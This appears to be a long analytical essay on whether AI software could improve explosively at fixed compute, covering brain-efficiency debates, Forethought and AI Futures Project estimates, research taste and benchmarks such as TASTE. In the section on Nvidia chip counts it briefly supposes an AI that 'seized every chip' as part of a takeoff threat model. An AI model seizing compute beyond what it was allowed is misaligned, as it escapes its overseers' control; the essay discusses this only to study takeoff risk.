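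Physicists interviewed by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also differed in how efficient they thought the brain was. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert argued that the brain uses so much energy that there has presumably been strong evolutionary pressure to save it. He added that physicists in his field don't consider reversible computing viable. Both could be right, because the brain may be as efficient as living cells allow and still be far from Landauer's limit.

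The dispute led to a small prize contest in 2023. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the organiser was at first unconvinced by DaemonicSigil, whose post seemed to retreat to the weaker claim that exotic reversible computers might beat the brain. After more than 100 technical comments, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named four winners: DaemonicSigil, Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil and spxtr. Spxtr had calculated that a particular coaxial cable loses less heat than Cannell's supposed minimum. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, was now much more sceptical and thought Cannell's model of energy use was probably invalid, but still found many of his points about design trade-offs sensible. The organiser judged as a layman who had contributed new technical arguments, and did not count arguments about Foom itself.

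A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post pointed out that rewriting a program doesn't change the thermodynamic efficiency of the chip it runs on, and that Yudkowsky had never assumed it did. Cannell replied that the brain is reasonably efficient in both hardware and software, but conceded that his argument about software was "softer and less quantitative".

### Whether evolution has already found the best software

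Cannell claims that the brain lies close to a Pareto frontier. A design is on the frontier if improving it in one respect makes it worse in another. Heavier cars, for example, protect their passengers better but burn more fuel. New technologies start far from the frontier, where engineers can improve several things at once. These easy gains run out as a technology approaches the frontier.

A brain on the frontier could still be far from the best design for science. Birds may fly further than a jet on the same energy, but a jet is faster and carries hundreds of people. An AI can likewise trade away whatever a brain needs only for survival. The fourth premise requires that this trade use no extra compute, but an AI could still use more memory, fill a warehouse or learn from data that no child could see.

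Cannell bases his claim about software mainly on convergence. Nervous systems have been evolving for about half a billion years and, he argues, many distant lineages arrived at similar solutions. AI researchers then copied or rediscovered them. The common solution is to use neural networks to approximate Bayesian inference, the mathematically correct way to revise beliefs in light of evidence. If so many searches found the same solution, a radically better design is probably very hard to find, and Cannell thinks each further year of smooth progress makes one less likely.

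This is a good reason to expect future AI systems to be neural networks of some kind, but a weaker reason to think that existing neural networks are close to the best possible. The 44-fold gain that OpenAI measured in image recognition took place entirely within neural networks. Brains in all the animal lineages had to be made of living cells, so they may share the limits of those cells. AI researchers took the idea of a neural network from the brain, so they did not discover it independently.

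Cannell also cites his forecasting record, since he expected well in advance that larger neural networks would lead to general AI. That prediction was about the value of compute, so it isn't evidence of how much better the software could get. He also concedes that he has found room for "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude of improvement here and there, though he thinks developers will need much of it just to reach powerful AI.

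Cannell's comparison with video games holds up better. A reader objected that finished games are less efficient than they could be, because studios try to save their programmers' time more than computing power. But the same reader guessed that a studio with unlimited money could at least halve the computing power The Witcher 3 needs. This supports Cannell unless the true figure is much higher, because a factor of two is far less than several orders of magnitude.

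Yudkowsky also thought it obvious that a skilled builder with a fast serial machine could create general intelligence with fewer total operations than the brain uses, though he didn't say how many fewer. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another in a second, while a brain manages about a hundred. Some tasks need long chains of steps, each depending on the one before, and a brain can only compensate for its slowness by doing enormous numbers of things in parallel.

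Cannell replied that a large modern chip has almost 100 billion transistors, and a purely serial program leaves most of them idle. He and Yudkowsky were counting different things, since a serial program might need fewer operations and still take longer on AI companies' chips, which do most of their calculations in parallel. One reader accepted Yudkowsky's principle but was about 80 percent confident that he was wrong about the size of the gain, because recent experience suggests that nobody can make the main human pattern-recognition algorithms much more efficient.

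### The chimpanzee objection

A commenter objected that if chimpanzee brains were also near a Pareto frontier, this did not stop humans from pulling far ahead of them, so it need not stop AI from pulling far ahead of humans. If chimpanzee brains were not near the frontier, the commenter argued, Cannell has to explain why evolution brought human brains there but not those of such a close relative.

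Cannell argues that humans have ordinary primate brains that learn with more compute. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he estimates that the compute used in learning grew about tenfold. A larger brain contributed a factor of three, a longer childhood another three, and adjustments to the design a little more. He argues that this was enough for language to emerge. Without language, each animal learns from its own life, which lasts about a billion seconds at most, and its knowledge dies with it. A child with language also inherits a compressed summary of what everyone before has learned. Cannell thinks that humans without culture are not much smarter than apes. He also thinks this transition can happen only once, because brains either share their knowledge or don't, and he sees no level beyond sharing.

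Several commenters doubted that there was only one such step. One pointed out that people had fire, stone tools and probably language long before they had farming, and that a few new ideas in Renaissance Europe later made progress much faster. Cannell agreed that writing, printing and computers had kept improving how people share knowledge, but said that these improvements happened outside the brain. The commenter accepted this but argued that if small changes in how people think have had such large effects, a modest improvement in AI might too.

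Another reply was that people share only a little of what they know. When a great scientist dies, the intuitions and skills they never managed to put into words are lost. An AI that can copy itself loses none of this, and AIs that could merge what they had learned would have a further advantage. Cannell accepted that people lose a lot in this way, but thought they had already written down much of the most important knowledge.

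Other readers suggested improvements that evolution could not make, such as giving a fully trained brain more capacity or rewiring half of the visual cortex to do mathematics. Cannell replied that a larger brain already brings diminishing returns when it has only a billion seconds of experience to learn from. The counterargument was that a larger working memory would help with problems too complex for anyone to hold in mind, and that mathematics supplies unlimited material to learn from without new experience. Rewiring is the better example for the fourth premise, because extra capacity uses extra compute.

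If Cannell's account of human evolution is right, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is poor evidence for gains from better software at fixed compute, because much of the gap came from a tenfold increase in compute and from culture. But those factors don't explain what set Einstein apart from his colleagues, who had brains of about the same size, childhoods of about the same length and the same physics journals to read.

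### What a lifetime of learning costs

To compare an AI's learning with a person's, we need a figure for the compute in a lifetime of human learning, such as Davidson and colleagues' 10²⁴ FLOP. Cannell works out his own from the synapses:

10¹⁴ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²³ operations.

Only some of the brain's connections are active at any moment, and today's chips are bad at skipping the inactive ones. Cannell therefore thinks a chip might need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to do the same work, or 10²⁵ FLOP over 32 years. His range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for 2023 chips is higher partly because those chips could do about a thousand calculations in the time it took to fetch one number from memory, whereas a synapse stores its number where it uses it.

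The physicist Jared Kaplan, in another interview with Open Philanthropy, thought that most of the brain's computation probably consists of signals between synapses, which supports this way of counting. But a commenter on the prize results objected that synaptic operations and FLOP are not comparable. A chip rated at a million FLOP per second can take in a million pairs of numbers each second and return their sums or products, and nobody can test a brain that way. The commenter also noted, citing a study by Joe Carlsmith, that estimating the compute needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms doesn't establish the least compute that could do the same job in another way.

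In 2023 Cannell expected human-level AI to need about as much training compute as GPT-4, which he put at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers have since exceeded the top of the range he gave. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. The best models of October 2026 outperform most experts in some kinds of mathematics and programming, but no company claims to have automated all of its AI research. This suggests that AI software still learns less efficiently than people do, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because these models have also learned far more subjects than anyone could in a lifetime.

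Cannell's count of chips is out of date too. He estimated that Nvidia made a few hundred thousand high-end AI chips a year, based on annual revenue of $27 billion and a price of about $27,000 per chip. Fortune (August 2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reported $89 billion from data centres in one quarter. If half of that pays for chips at $40,000 each, Nvidia sells more than a million every three months, and each is faster than those Cannell counted. The world's stock of AI computing power is therefore probably more than ten times what it was in 2023. If, as Cannell assumed, each level of capability takes ten times as much compute as the last, an AI that seized every chip now could get about one level further than it could have in the same time in 2023. That affects his argument against Foom, but not the fourth premise.

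### If human learning were the ceiling

Even if nobody can ever design a more efficient learner than the human brain, an AI that learns less efficiently could still improve until it caught up. If a company needs 10²⁸ FLOP to train an AI as good as a top researcher, and a person reaches that level with 10²⁴, the AI's learning efficiency can rise 10,000-fold before it matches the person's.

The company could use this improvement to train an equally good AI with 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 chips from 2023 running at full speed could do in a little over a day. Or it could keep using 10²⁸ FLOP and train something like a brain with 100 times as many synapses that learns from 100 times as much experience. Each copy would need more compute to run, so the company could run fewer of them. Nobody knows how able such a mind would be, but there is no reason to expect its ability to stop at Einstein's level.

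Even if the brain's algorithm is the best possible, better software could take an AI past the best humans without more compute, as long as the AI started with far more compute than a brain uses and used it less efficiently than a brain does. Cannell expects superhuman AI, and argues only that its abilities will grow predictably with compute.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use the same figures of 10²⁸ and 10²⁴ FLOP in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and call the comparison "very toy". They assume that training the first AI able to do all of AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP. They also assume that the trained AI needs about as much compute as a human expert to do the same work. They put the gap in training compute between the AI and the brain at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, to allow for uncertainty in both figures.

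### How far human learning is from the limit

Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much more efficient than human learning an AI could become. They consider seven possible sources of improvement.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More training for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times | A rule for training language models |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times | Experts spend at most 8 hours a day on it |
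| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | People learn faster from excellent teachers |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Real constraints, but a guess at their cost |
| Combining the best human variants | 3 to 10 times | Differences in ability between people |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Evolution searches blindly; the size is a guess |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times | Language is slow; the size is a guess |

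Multiplying the low figures together gives almost 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI and human learning brings the total to between 6 and 16.

Only one row, on combining the best human variants, draws on differences like the one between Einstein and an average physicist. It accounts for 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude. Someone who attributed Einstein's achievements entirely to luck could remove this row and barely change the total. The estimate's case for software better than the human level therefore depends mostly on the other rows.

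The largest figure in the table comes from an analogy with language models. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute when it is trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter (mostly weights). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If it takes in one piece of data per second, it gets only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years, roughly two million times too few by this rule. Forethought calculates that a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with about 30,000 times less compute.

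We can test the analogy with DeepMind's own formula, which predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28.

For N = 10¹⁴ and D = 10⁹, the size term is about 0.007 and the data term is 1.24, so the network is far too large for the data it gets. The network that reaches the same error with the least compute has about 250 million parameters and trains on about 8 billion tokens. It is smaller than most versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model that often lost coherence after a few paragraphs.

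No network of that size comes close to human ability, so the formula can't describe human learning well. People must learn much more from each second of experience than a language model learns from a token. The brain may still be short of data, because nobody lives long enough to give it more, but we can't use the formula to estimate how much compute an AI would save by training on more data.

The brain's physical constraints are easier to identify than to measure. Its signals travel slowly, and unlike AI systems, it can't use one set of connection strengths in several places at once. Each synapse adjusts using only nearby information, while the usual method of training an AI works out how every parameter affected the final error. The genome holds no more than about 10⁹ bits, which limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be. But chips have constraints too, especially in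 fetching data from memory. And evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, while a new AI algorithm has to work on existing chips.

A gain of 16 orders of magnitude would be far beyond anything in the history of AI. Forethought cites Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and no examples of much larger gains over any period. The gain could not all go into reducing the compute needed for training, because a company could then train an expert AI researcher with 10¹² FLOP, which a 2023 chip could perform in a thousandth of a second. Davidson and Houlden therefore measure the improvement in ability at fixed compute, expressed as the extra compute the old software would have needed to improve as much. Their range equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, and in their model progress slows as software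 nears the limit.

The range depends so heavily on guesses that it is weak evidence for any particular figure. The 2 to 6 orders of magnitude below human learning have better support, because people show that more efficient learning is possible.

### Learning from less data

Children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text. In the BabyLM Challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues described in 2023, research teams trained language models on at most 100 million words. The winning design did better on the contest's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The tests cover grammar and simple understanding, not research, but the result suggests that much of the gap in data comes from how developers train their models.

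A learner that needs less data does not necessarily need less compute. The winning teams ran through the same text many times, and after a second contest in 2024 the organisers found that entries with more training compute tended to score higher. The brain may also use more compute to learn from less data. If childhood accounts for a third of the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP, a child's brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word it hears. The largest Llama 3 model used about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP per token, over a thousand times less. Most of a child's brain activity has nothing to do with language, but the comparison suggests that the gap in learning efficiency is much smaller than the 100,000-fold gap in data.

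Steven Byrnes, a winner of the prize contest, nevertheless thinks the difference in software is large. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human cortex uses a learning algorithm far more powerful than those behind language models, and that AI researchers have not yet discovered it. His evidence is that people invented language, science and technology with nobody to imitate, whereas language models learn most of what they know by imitating human text. He expects the algorithm to be fairly simple and to need little compute. He guesses that once an AI built on it did anything impressive, making it superhuman would take between 0 and 30 more person-years of work.

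Byrnes and Cannell agree that the cortex is a general learning machine with a fairly simple algorithm. Cannell thinks deep learning already uses essentially the same algorithm, which leaves little room for a sudden gain, while Byrnes thinks it uses a different and weaker one. If Byrnes is right, a single discovery could bring AI most of the way to human learning, and companies would already own far more chips than the new method needed.

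The contrast is less sharp than Byrnes suggests, because the newest language models also learn by attempting problems and finding out which attempts succeed. This has greatly improved their mathematics and programming. Nobody has built Byrnes's algorithm, so the amount of compute it needs is a guess based on neuroscience. A method that is simple to describe may also depend on many small settings that evolution took a long time to tune. And the cortex can prove that learning as efficient as a human's is possible, but it is no evidence that an algorithm could do better.

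## How much a better researcher speeds up AI research

The fifth premise claims that an AI could find much better algorithms, if they exist, fast enough for progress to accelerate. Whether it could depends partly on how much more someone as talented as Einstein would achieve in AI research than an ordinary researcher. AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, using chips that their colleagues also want, whereas Einstein could develop relativity with pen and paper. If the number of chips is fixed, a company can run only so many experiments, so a better researcher helps mainly by choosing better ones and learning more from them.

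### Research taste

Researchers call this skill research taste. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical forecast of how AI could automate its own development, treats it separately from coding. Better coders get each experiment running sooner. People with better taste set better research directions, pick better experiments and draw better conclusions from the results. The model multiplies the two contributions:

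research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Throughput is the amount of experimental work a company completes, and it depends on both programmers and chips. Extra programmers help less and less once most experiments are waiting for a free chip. Better taste isn't limited this way in the formula, because doubling the average experiment's value doubles research effort on the same chips.

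An earlier model by Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, shows how better taste could speed up research. In *Pseudocode for the model*, ten research teams choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. A team with a taste of 4 draws four at random and runs the one that promises the most progress for the time it takes, while a team with a taste of 1 runs the first one it draws.

Suppose that one experiment in a hundred leads to an improvement. A team with a taste of 1 finds an improvement in 1 percent of its runs, and a team with a taste of 4 in almost 4 percent, so the second team makes nearly four times as much progress with the same compute. But if one experiment in three leads to an improvement, the second team succeeds 80 percent of the time and the first 33 percent, a difference of only 2.4 times. Even a team with perfect taste would succeed only three times as often as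 the first. Taste therefore helps most where good experiments are rare, and its benefit is limited by how much better the best available experiments are than the ones people already run.

Nobody knows the limit on how much a better researcher can speed up AI research. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay from the time of GPT-4, leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing AI. The lower figure is plausible if progress comes from many small successes that each require a lot of routine work, and the higher one if people regularly miss breakthroughs they could have spotted in data they already had.

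### How much taste varies

The AI Futures Model assumes that taste follows a log-normal distribution among human researchers. It gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SD higher, a taste of 3.7. If we round the distance to 3 SD, each SD multiplies taste by

3.7^(1/3) ≈ 1.55.

In Shockley's laboratories, the number of papers a researcher published rose about 2.7-fold per standard deviation. A smaller figure for taste makes sense, because publishing papers also depends on writing, persistence and the other factors he listed.

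At a 1.55-fold increase in taste per SD, a researcher would need to be about 5.3 SD above the median to have ten times the median taste. Only about one person in 17 million is that far above the median, and the world has far fewer than 17 million AI researchers. So if the model is right, no human AI researcher has ten times the median taste.

An AI's research taste could improve beyond the human range. In the model, it rises by a fixed number of standard deviations (SDs) each time the AI's effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that present-day methods would need to produce an equally good system, so better software raises it without new chips. One of the project's milestones is an AI that exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median. The best researcher is about 3 SD above the median and has 3.7 times the median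 researcher's taste, so this AI would be about 9 SD above the median and have 3.7³, or about 50, times the median researcher's taste.

A commenter on the model had no idea whether someone at 9 SD could find research ideas 50 times better. One reply said the model also has an upper limit on taste, so growth falls below the exponential curve as an AI approaches that limit. The reply also cited a survey of 12 people, with a warning to treat it very cautiously. If taste is exponential, it should grow by the same factor per SD from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The survey answers implied that the ratio of these two growth rates was 1.01 if the top person is the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if the top person is the best of 100, so taste didn't seem to level off among the best humans. But the best of 1,000 people is only a little over 3 SD above the median,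 and 12 people's impressions of that range are weak evidence about 9 SD.

Commenters also questioned how the model calculates a company's overall taste. It averages taste across all researchers, and an AI replaces any human whose taste is worse than its own. In a company of 1,000 people with the assumed spread, average taste is about 1.1, and three star researchers with a taste of 3.7 each contribute only 1 percent of the total between them. Yet those three may decide what everyone else works on. The developers agreed that the average was a simplification. They had meant to try another formula but ran out of time, and an accurate version would have to track how much compute each person controls.

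If this objection is right, an AI that only equals the best humans is less valuable than in the model. There, such an AI more than triples the company's taste, from 1.1 to 3.7. But if three stars already choose most of the experiments, the company's effective taste is already close to 3.7, and the AI would add little. An AI with better taste than the stars could still improve every project they direct.

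Another commenter described taste as rules of thumb that people learn from their own or others' experiments, and that go out of date as the field moves on. An AI could gain a lot of taste from textbooks and interviews, but this would be a one-time gain. After that it would need results from new experiments, which use compute. This resembles Cannell's point about programmers who had practised for longer, and it suggests that taste may be harder to improve than software, which someone can rewrite.

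In the model, whether taste can drive an explosion depends on two opposing effects. Better taste produces better software, which produces AI with better taste, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last under the project's median settings. In 38 percent of simulations the doublings came faster and faster, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. To estimate how quickly AI gains taste, the project used how quickly AI has crossed the human range on other measures. That speed varies enormously between subjects, as the histories of chess and mathematics show.

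In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two kinds of evidence to the model, AI revenue and how much AI speeds up coding, but neither measures taste directly.

### The speed-ups behind AI 2027

The same group made larger estimates earlier in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how many weeks of software progress without AI would equal one week with it. They consider an AI as good as a company's top coder and one as good as its best researcher. In both cases, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes its tasks 30 times as fast as the best human.

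They estimate that the AI coder would code about 100 times faster but speed up research as a whole only about fivefold, because the experiments still have to run and people still have to decide which ones are worth running. Most of the gain would come from using chips better. Their breakdown for the AI researcher multiplies that fivefold gain by further factors.

| Source of the speed-up | AI coder | Further gain from AI researcher |
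|---|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failures early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better taste from more thinkers | none | 2 to 8 |
| Better taste from better thinkers | none | 1.5 to 5 |
| Blind spots that copies share | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
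| Total speed-up | about 5 | 417, including the first 5 |

The increase from 5 to 417 is a factor of about 83. At the middle of each range, the two rows on taste contribute a factor of about 11, and the other rows together contribute a factor of about 7. The AI coder gets no credit for taste, though Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that it would probably help a little with choosing experiments.

They write that 417 "feels too high", and they forecast 25 instead. One reason to doubt the higher figure is that the factors probably overlap. For example, stopping an experiment early saves less compute if researchers have already made it smaller. An earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies shows the same effect. The respondents imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. When asked directly, they expected overall progress to be about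 five times faster on average, but their estimates for the separate factors multiplied to about 14.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put more trust in a calculation that builds up the AI workforce in stages. If everyone works 30 times faster, each person has a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of thought. They estimate that this would cut the benefit to about 22 percent, so progress would be about seven times faster. Having 30 times as many workers adds a factor of 3, making everyone as good as the best adds 2.5, and shared blind spots take away about half:

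7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26.

The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times from taste alone. A real company already has some excellent people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that replacing its actual staff with people as good as its best would achieve only half of the gain. They halved it multiplicatively, by taking the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

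On these figures, raising every researcher to the level of the best helps much less than making researchers faster and more numerous, which together give a gain of about 21. Someone who thought all researchers were equally able could remove the 2.5 and still expect AI to speed up research about tenfold. The evidence is thin throughout. For instance, the 22 percent is a guess that starts from a poll of six AI safety researchers.

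Differences in ability matter more in the next stage of the forecast. An AI two more jumps above the best researcher, each as large as the jump from median to best, would multiply progress by 3.25², or about 10, raising the speed-up from 25 to 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland are extrapolating from the average researcher through the best one, as Vivek did with Einstein. They expect that the choice of experiments could improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best humans, partly because they see no levelling off among the best.

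That shows only that the ceiling isn't just above the best humans. A thousandfold improvement would also require either experiments a thousand times as valuable as those top researchers run now, or results that contain far more useful information than those researchers notice. The later AI Futures Model is less optimistic than *AI 2027*, mostly because its estimate of how quickly AI gains taste is lower.

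### Pay as evidence of ability

Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to salaries as a sign that the best researchers are far ahead of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the stars at leading companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around a million dollars a year. The stars may earn over a hundred times as much as the average postdoctoral researcher in AI. If pay were proportional to ability, an AI that matched a star would be far better than one that matched an average researcher.

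But pay need not be proportional to ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed that small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several slightly worse people can't replace the best one. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, little more than 1 percent, but few people remember who came second.

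AI research meets both conditions. A single improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users. And since a company can't run every experiment, two very good researchers can't replace one who knows which experiments to run. Suppose a researcher decides how to use $500 million worth of computing time a year. A slightly better candidate, who would get 10 percent more out of it, is worth an extra $50 million a year.

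Competition pushes pay up further. If companies believe they are racing for a prize worth trillions of dollars, they will pay a great deal for a small increase in their chance of winning. Meta reportedly offered packages of $100 million to attract researchers from OpenAI. Some of that money may pay for things other than ability. A star researcher knows about experiments that the new employer hasn't run and would have to spend a lot to repeat. Many stars also manage teams, so part of their value comes from other people's work.

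An AI might not bring any of this. It may already have access to all its own company's results, and copying a star's judgement would not give it a rival's trade secrets. Epoch AI concludes that the gap in quality may be much smaller than the gap in pay, though it knows of no good way to measure quality. The survey of eight also suggests a smaller gap, since a company made up entirely of its best people would be only about six times as fast as one made up of median people. Epoch AI also doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely heavily on pay.

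### How well AI models judge research

If taste can be worth more than coding speed, it matters how much taste today's AI has. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the project through its fellowship programme.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, starting from questions based on 93 that people had written. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people assessed each one, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after the discussion. For each pair, a model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

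Guessing would score 50 percent, and other researchers agreed with the chosen answers about 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 percent, and the worst scored 41. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points in either direction. If all 19 models tested had been guessing, the best would have reached about 60 percent nearly half the time. Fable 5's result may not be pure luck, though, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it did more reasoning.

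Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with judgement, and better training might fix them fairly quickly. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to. When the proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 was right 69 percent of the time.

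The results also bear on whether taste is separate from coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats the two as a single skill, and one commenter suggested that they may be two ends of one scale, running from small tasks to large ones. If so, AI that automated coding should acquire taste soon afterwards. Yet Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models at long practical tasks, did no better than chance on TASTE. So far, progress in one skill seems to improve the other less than the single-scale view would predict.

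An earlier test, TastyBench (2025), used citations instead of expert opinion. It took 38 papers from early 2024 about training language models by trial and error and ranked them by how quickly they had gained citations. Models then read a short summary of each paper's main idea and predicted which of two papers ranked higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally bad at this. TastyBench had no human scores for comparison, so it concluded only that the models' taste was not superhuman. Fame also affects citations, and a model that reads only a summary can't tell how well the researchers carried out the idea.

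Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models and human experts could predict experimental results. Given two methods from published papers, they had to say which had performed better. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained for this and could look up earlier papers was right 64 percent of the time on questions about language processing. Human experts were right 49 percent of the time, which is about chance, and untrained models did no better than chance either. So training can teach a model at least one part of taste. The experts' poor result doesn't mean that people have no taste, because both methods in each pair had been good enough to publish, and choosing between them is a much narrower task than choosing what to study.

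All of these tests present ready-made options. A researcher also has to come up with them, notice when a result is surprising and decide when to give up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described SciResearch-Eval, a test that covers more of these skills. An AI agent designs its own experiments to measure how a material responds to heat, using a simulator that may be wrong, and must say how certain it is of its answers. This tests how well an agent learns from experiments, but the agent is given the question to study.

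Another problem with TASTE is that its correct answers are the opinions of experienced researchers, so a model with better taste than any of them would lose marks whenever it rightly disagreed. The researchers themselves agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues traced 17 percent of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, but 23 percent to different expectations about what would work and 21 percent to different views of what matters. None of these tests measures how much more progress a company would make if it followed the better judge, which the AI Futures Project's figure of 3.7 is supposed to measure.

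### Many copies or one better researcher

A company whose AI has only average taste can still run a great many copies of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures give a rough exchange rate. They estimate that 30 times as many workers would make research 3 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for other numbers,

speed-up = (number of copies)^0.32.

To match the 2.5-fold gain from making everyone as good as the best, the company would need about 17 times as many copies. A tenfold gain would take about 1,250 times as many. These increases are large but possible for a company that can run hundreds of thousands of copies. This conversion between ability and number of copies is most reliable for small differences in ability, because a few extra colleagues can often make up for someone being slightly less able. It may fail completely for large differences.

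Epoch AI gives an example of how adding very good researchers could fail to make up for the lack of a star. A company can run only ten large experiments. A star can learn something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. More very good researchers don't help much, since they all get the same two insights. If the third insight depends on seeing something that none of them can see, even a hundred copies of a very good researcher won't find it.

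Copies do much better when they think of different ideas and those ideas are easy to check. Suppose an average researcher has a 1 percent chance each week of thinking of the right solution. If a hundred of them think independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will find it that week. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof with very little computation, so the company can find the right answer among the hundred without needing taste. If each idea takes a large training run to test, the company can't try them all and still needs someone who can tell which one is promising. Copies of one model also may not think independently, and if all hundred always have the same idea, their chance is still only 1 percent.

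Even copies that think independently begin to duplicate one another's work. Epoch AI describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that compares AI research to picking apples, with better researchers as taller pickers. Each researcher finds new ideas in proportion to how many are left within reach. If one researcher would find a tenth of them in a year, ten would find about 65 percent and forty-four about 99 percent, after which more researchers of the same ability would add nearly nothing. A better researcher can reach ideas that nobody else has, so an AI slightly better than every human might gain more from its advantage than the best human gains over the second best.

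A company can copy its best model as easily as an average one, so it has to trade quantity for quality only if the better model takes more compute to run. Suppose it takes ten times as much, so the company can run only a tenth as many copies. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's exchange rate, that slows research by a factor of about 2.1. The better model is then worth running if its choices of experiments are more than 2.1 times as valuable. At a factor of 1.55 per SD, its taste must be at least 1.7 SD better.

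## Whether software gains compound when compute is fixed

Suppose a company hands all of its research to AI, and its software starts improving eight times as fast as before. If the software keeps improving at that rate, progress is fast but steady, which is not yet an explosion. Progress accelerates only if each improvement brings the next one sooner. With compute fixed, that can happen only if the improvements make the AI better at research.

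That research has to get better faster than new improvements get harder to find.

### What r measures

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its developers know enough to run two copies on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two copies need three months to write six papers, and four copies need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the number of copies keeps growing.

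Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first doubling still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half and the third just over one. If every later doubling followed this pattern, the number of copies would become infinite after eight months.

The dividing line is a factor of two. Each doubling of software doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much effort, and slows down if it takes more. Eth and Davidson express this with a number, r, which they call the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In their simplest version, each doubling takes

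2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer than the last, as in their example of a fizzle. If r is 3, each takes 37 percent less time, so a first doubling that took a month would lead to others of 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

"Software" here includes ability as well as efficiency. Eth and Davidson count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

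### Estimating r from past progress

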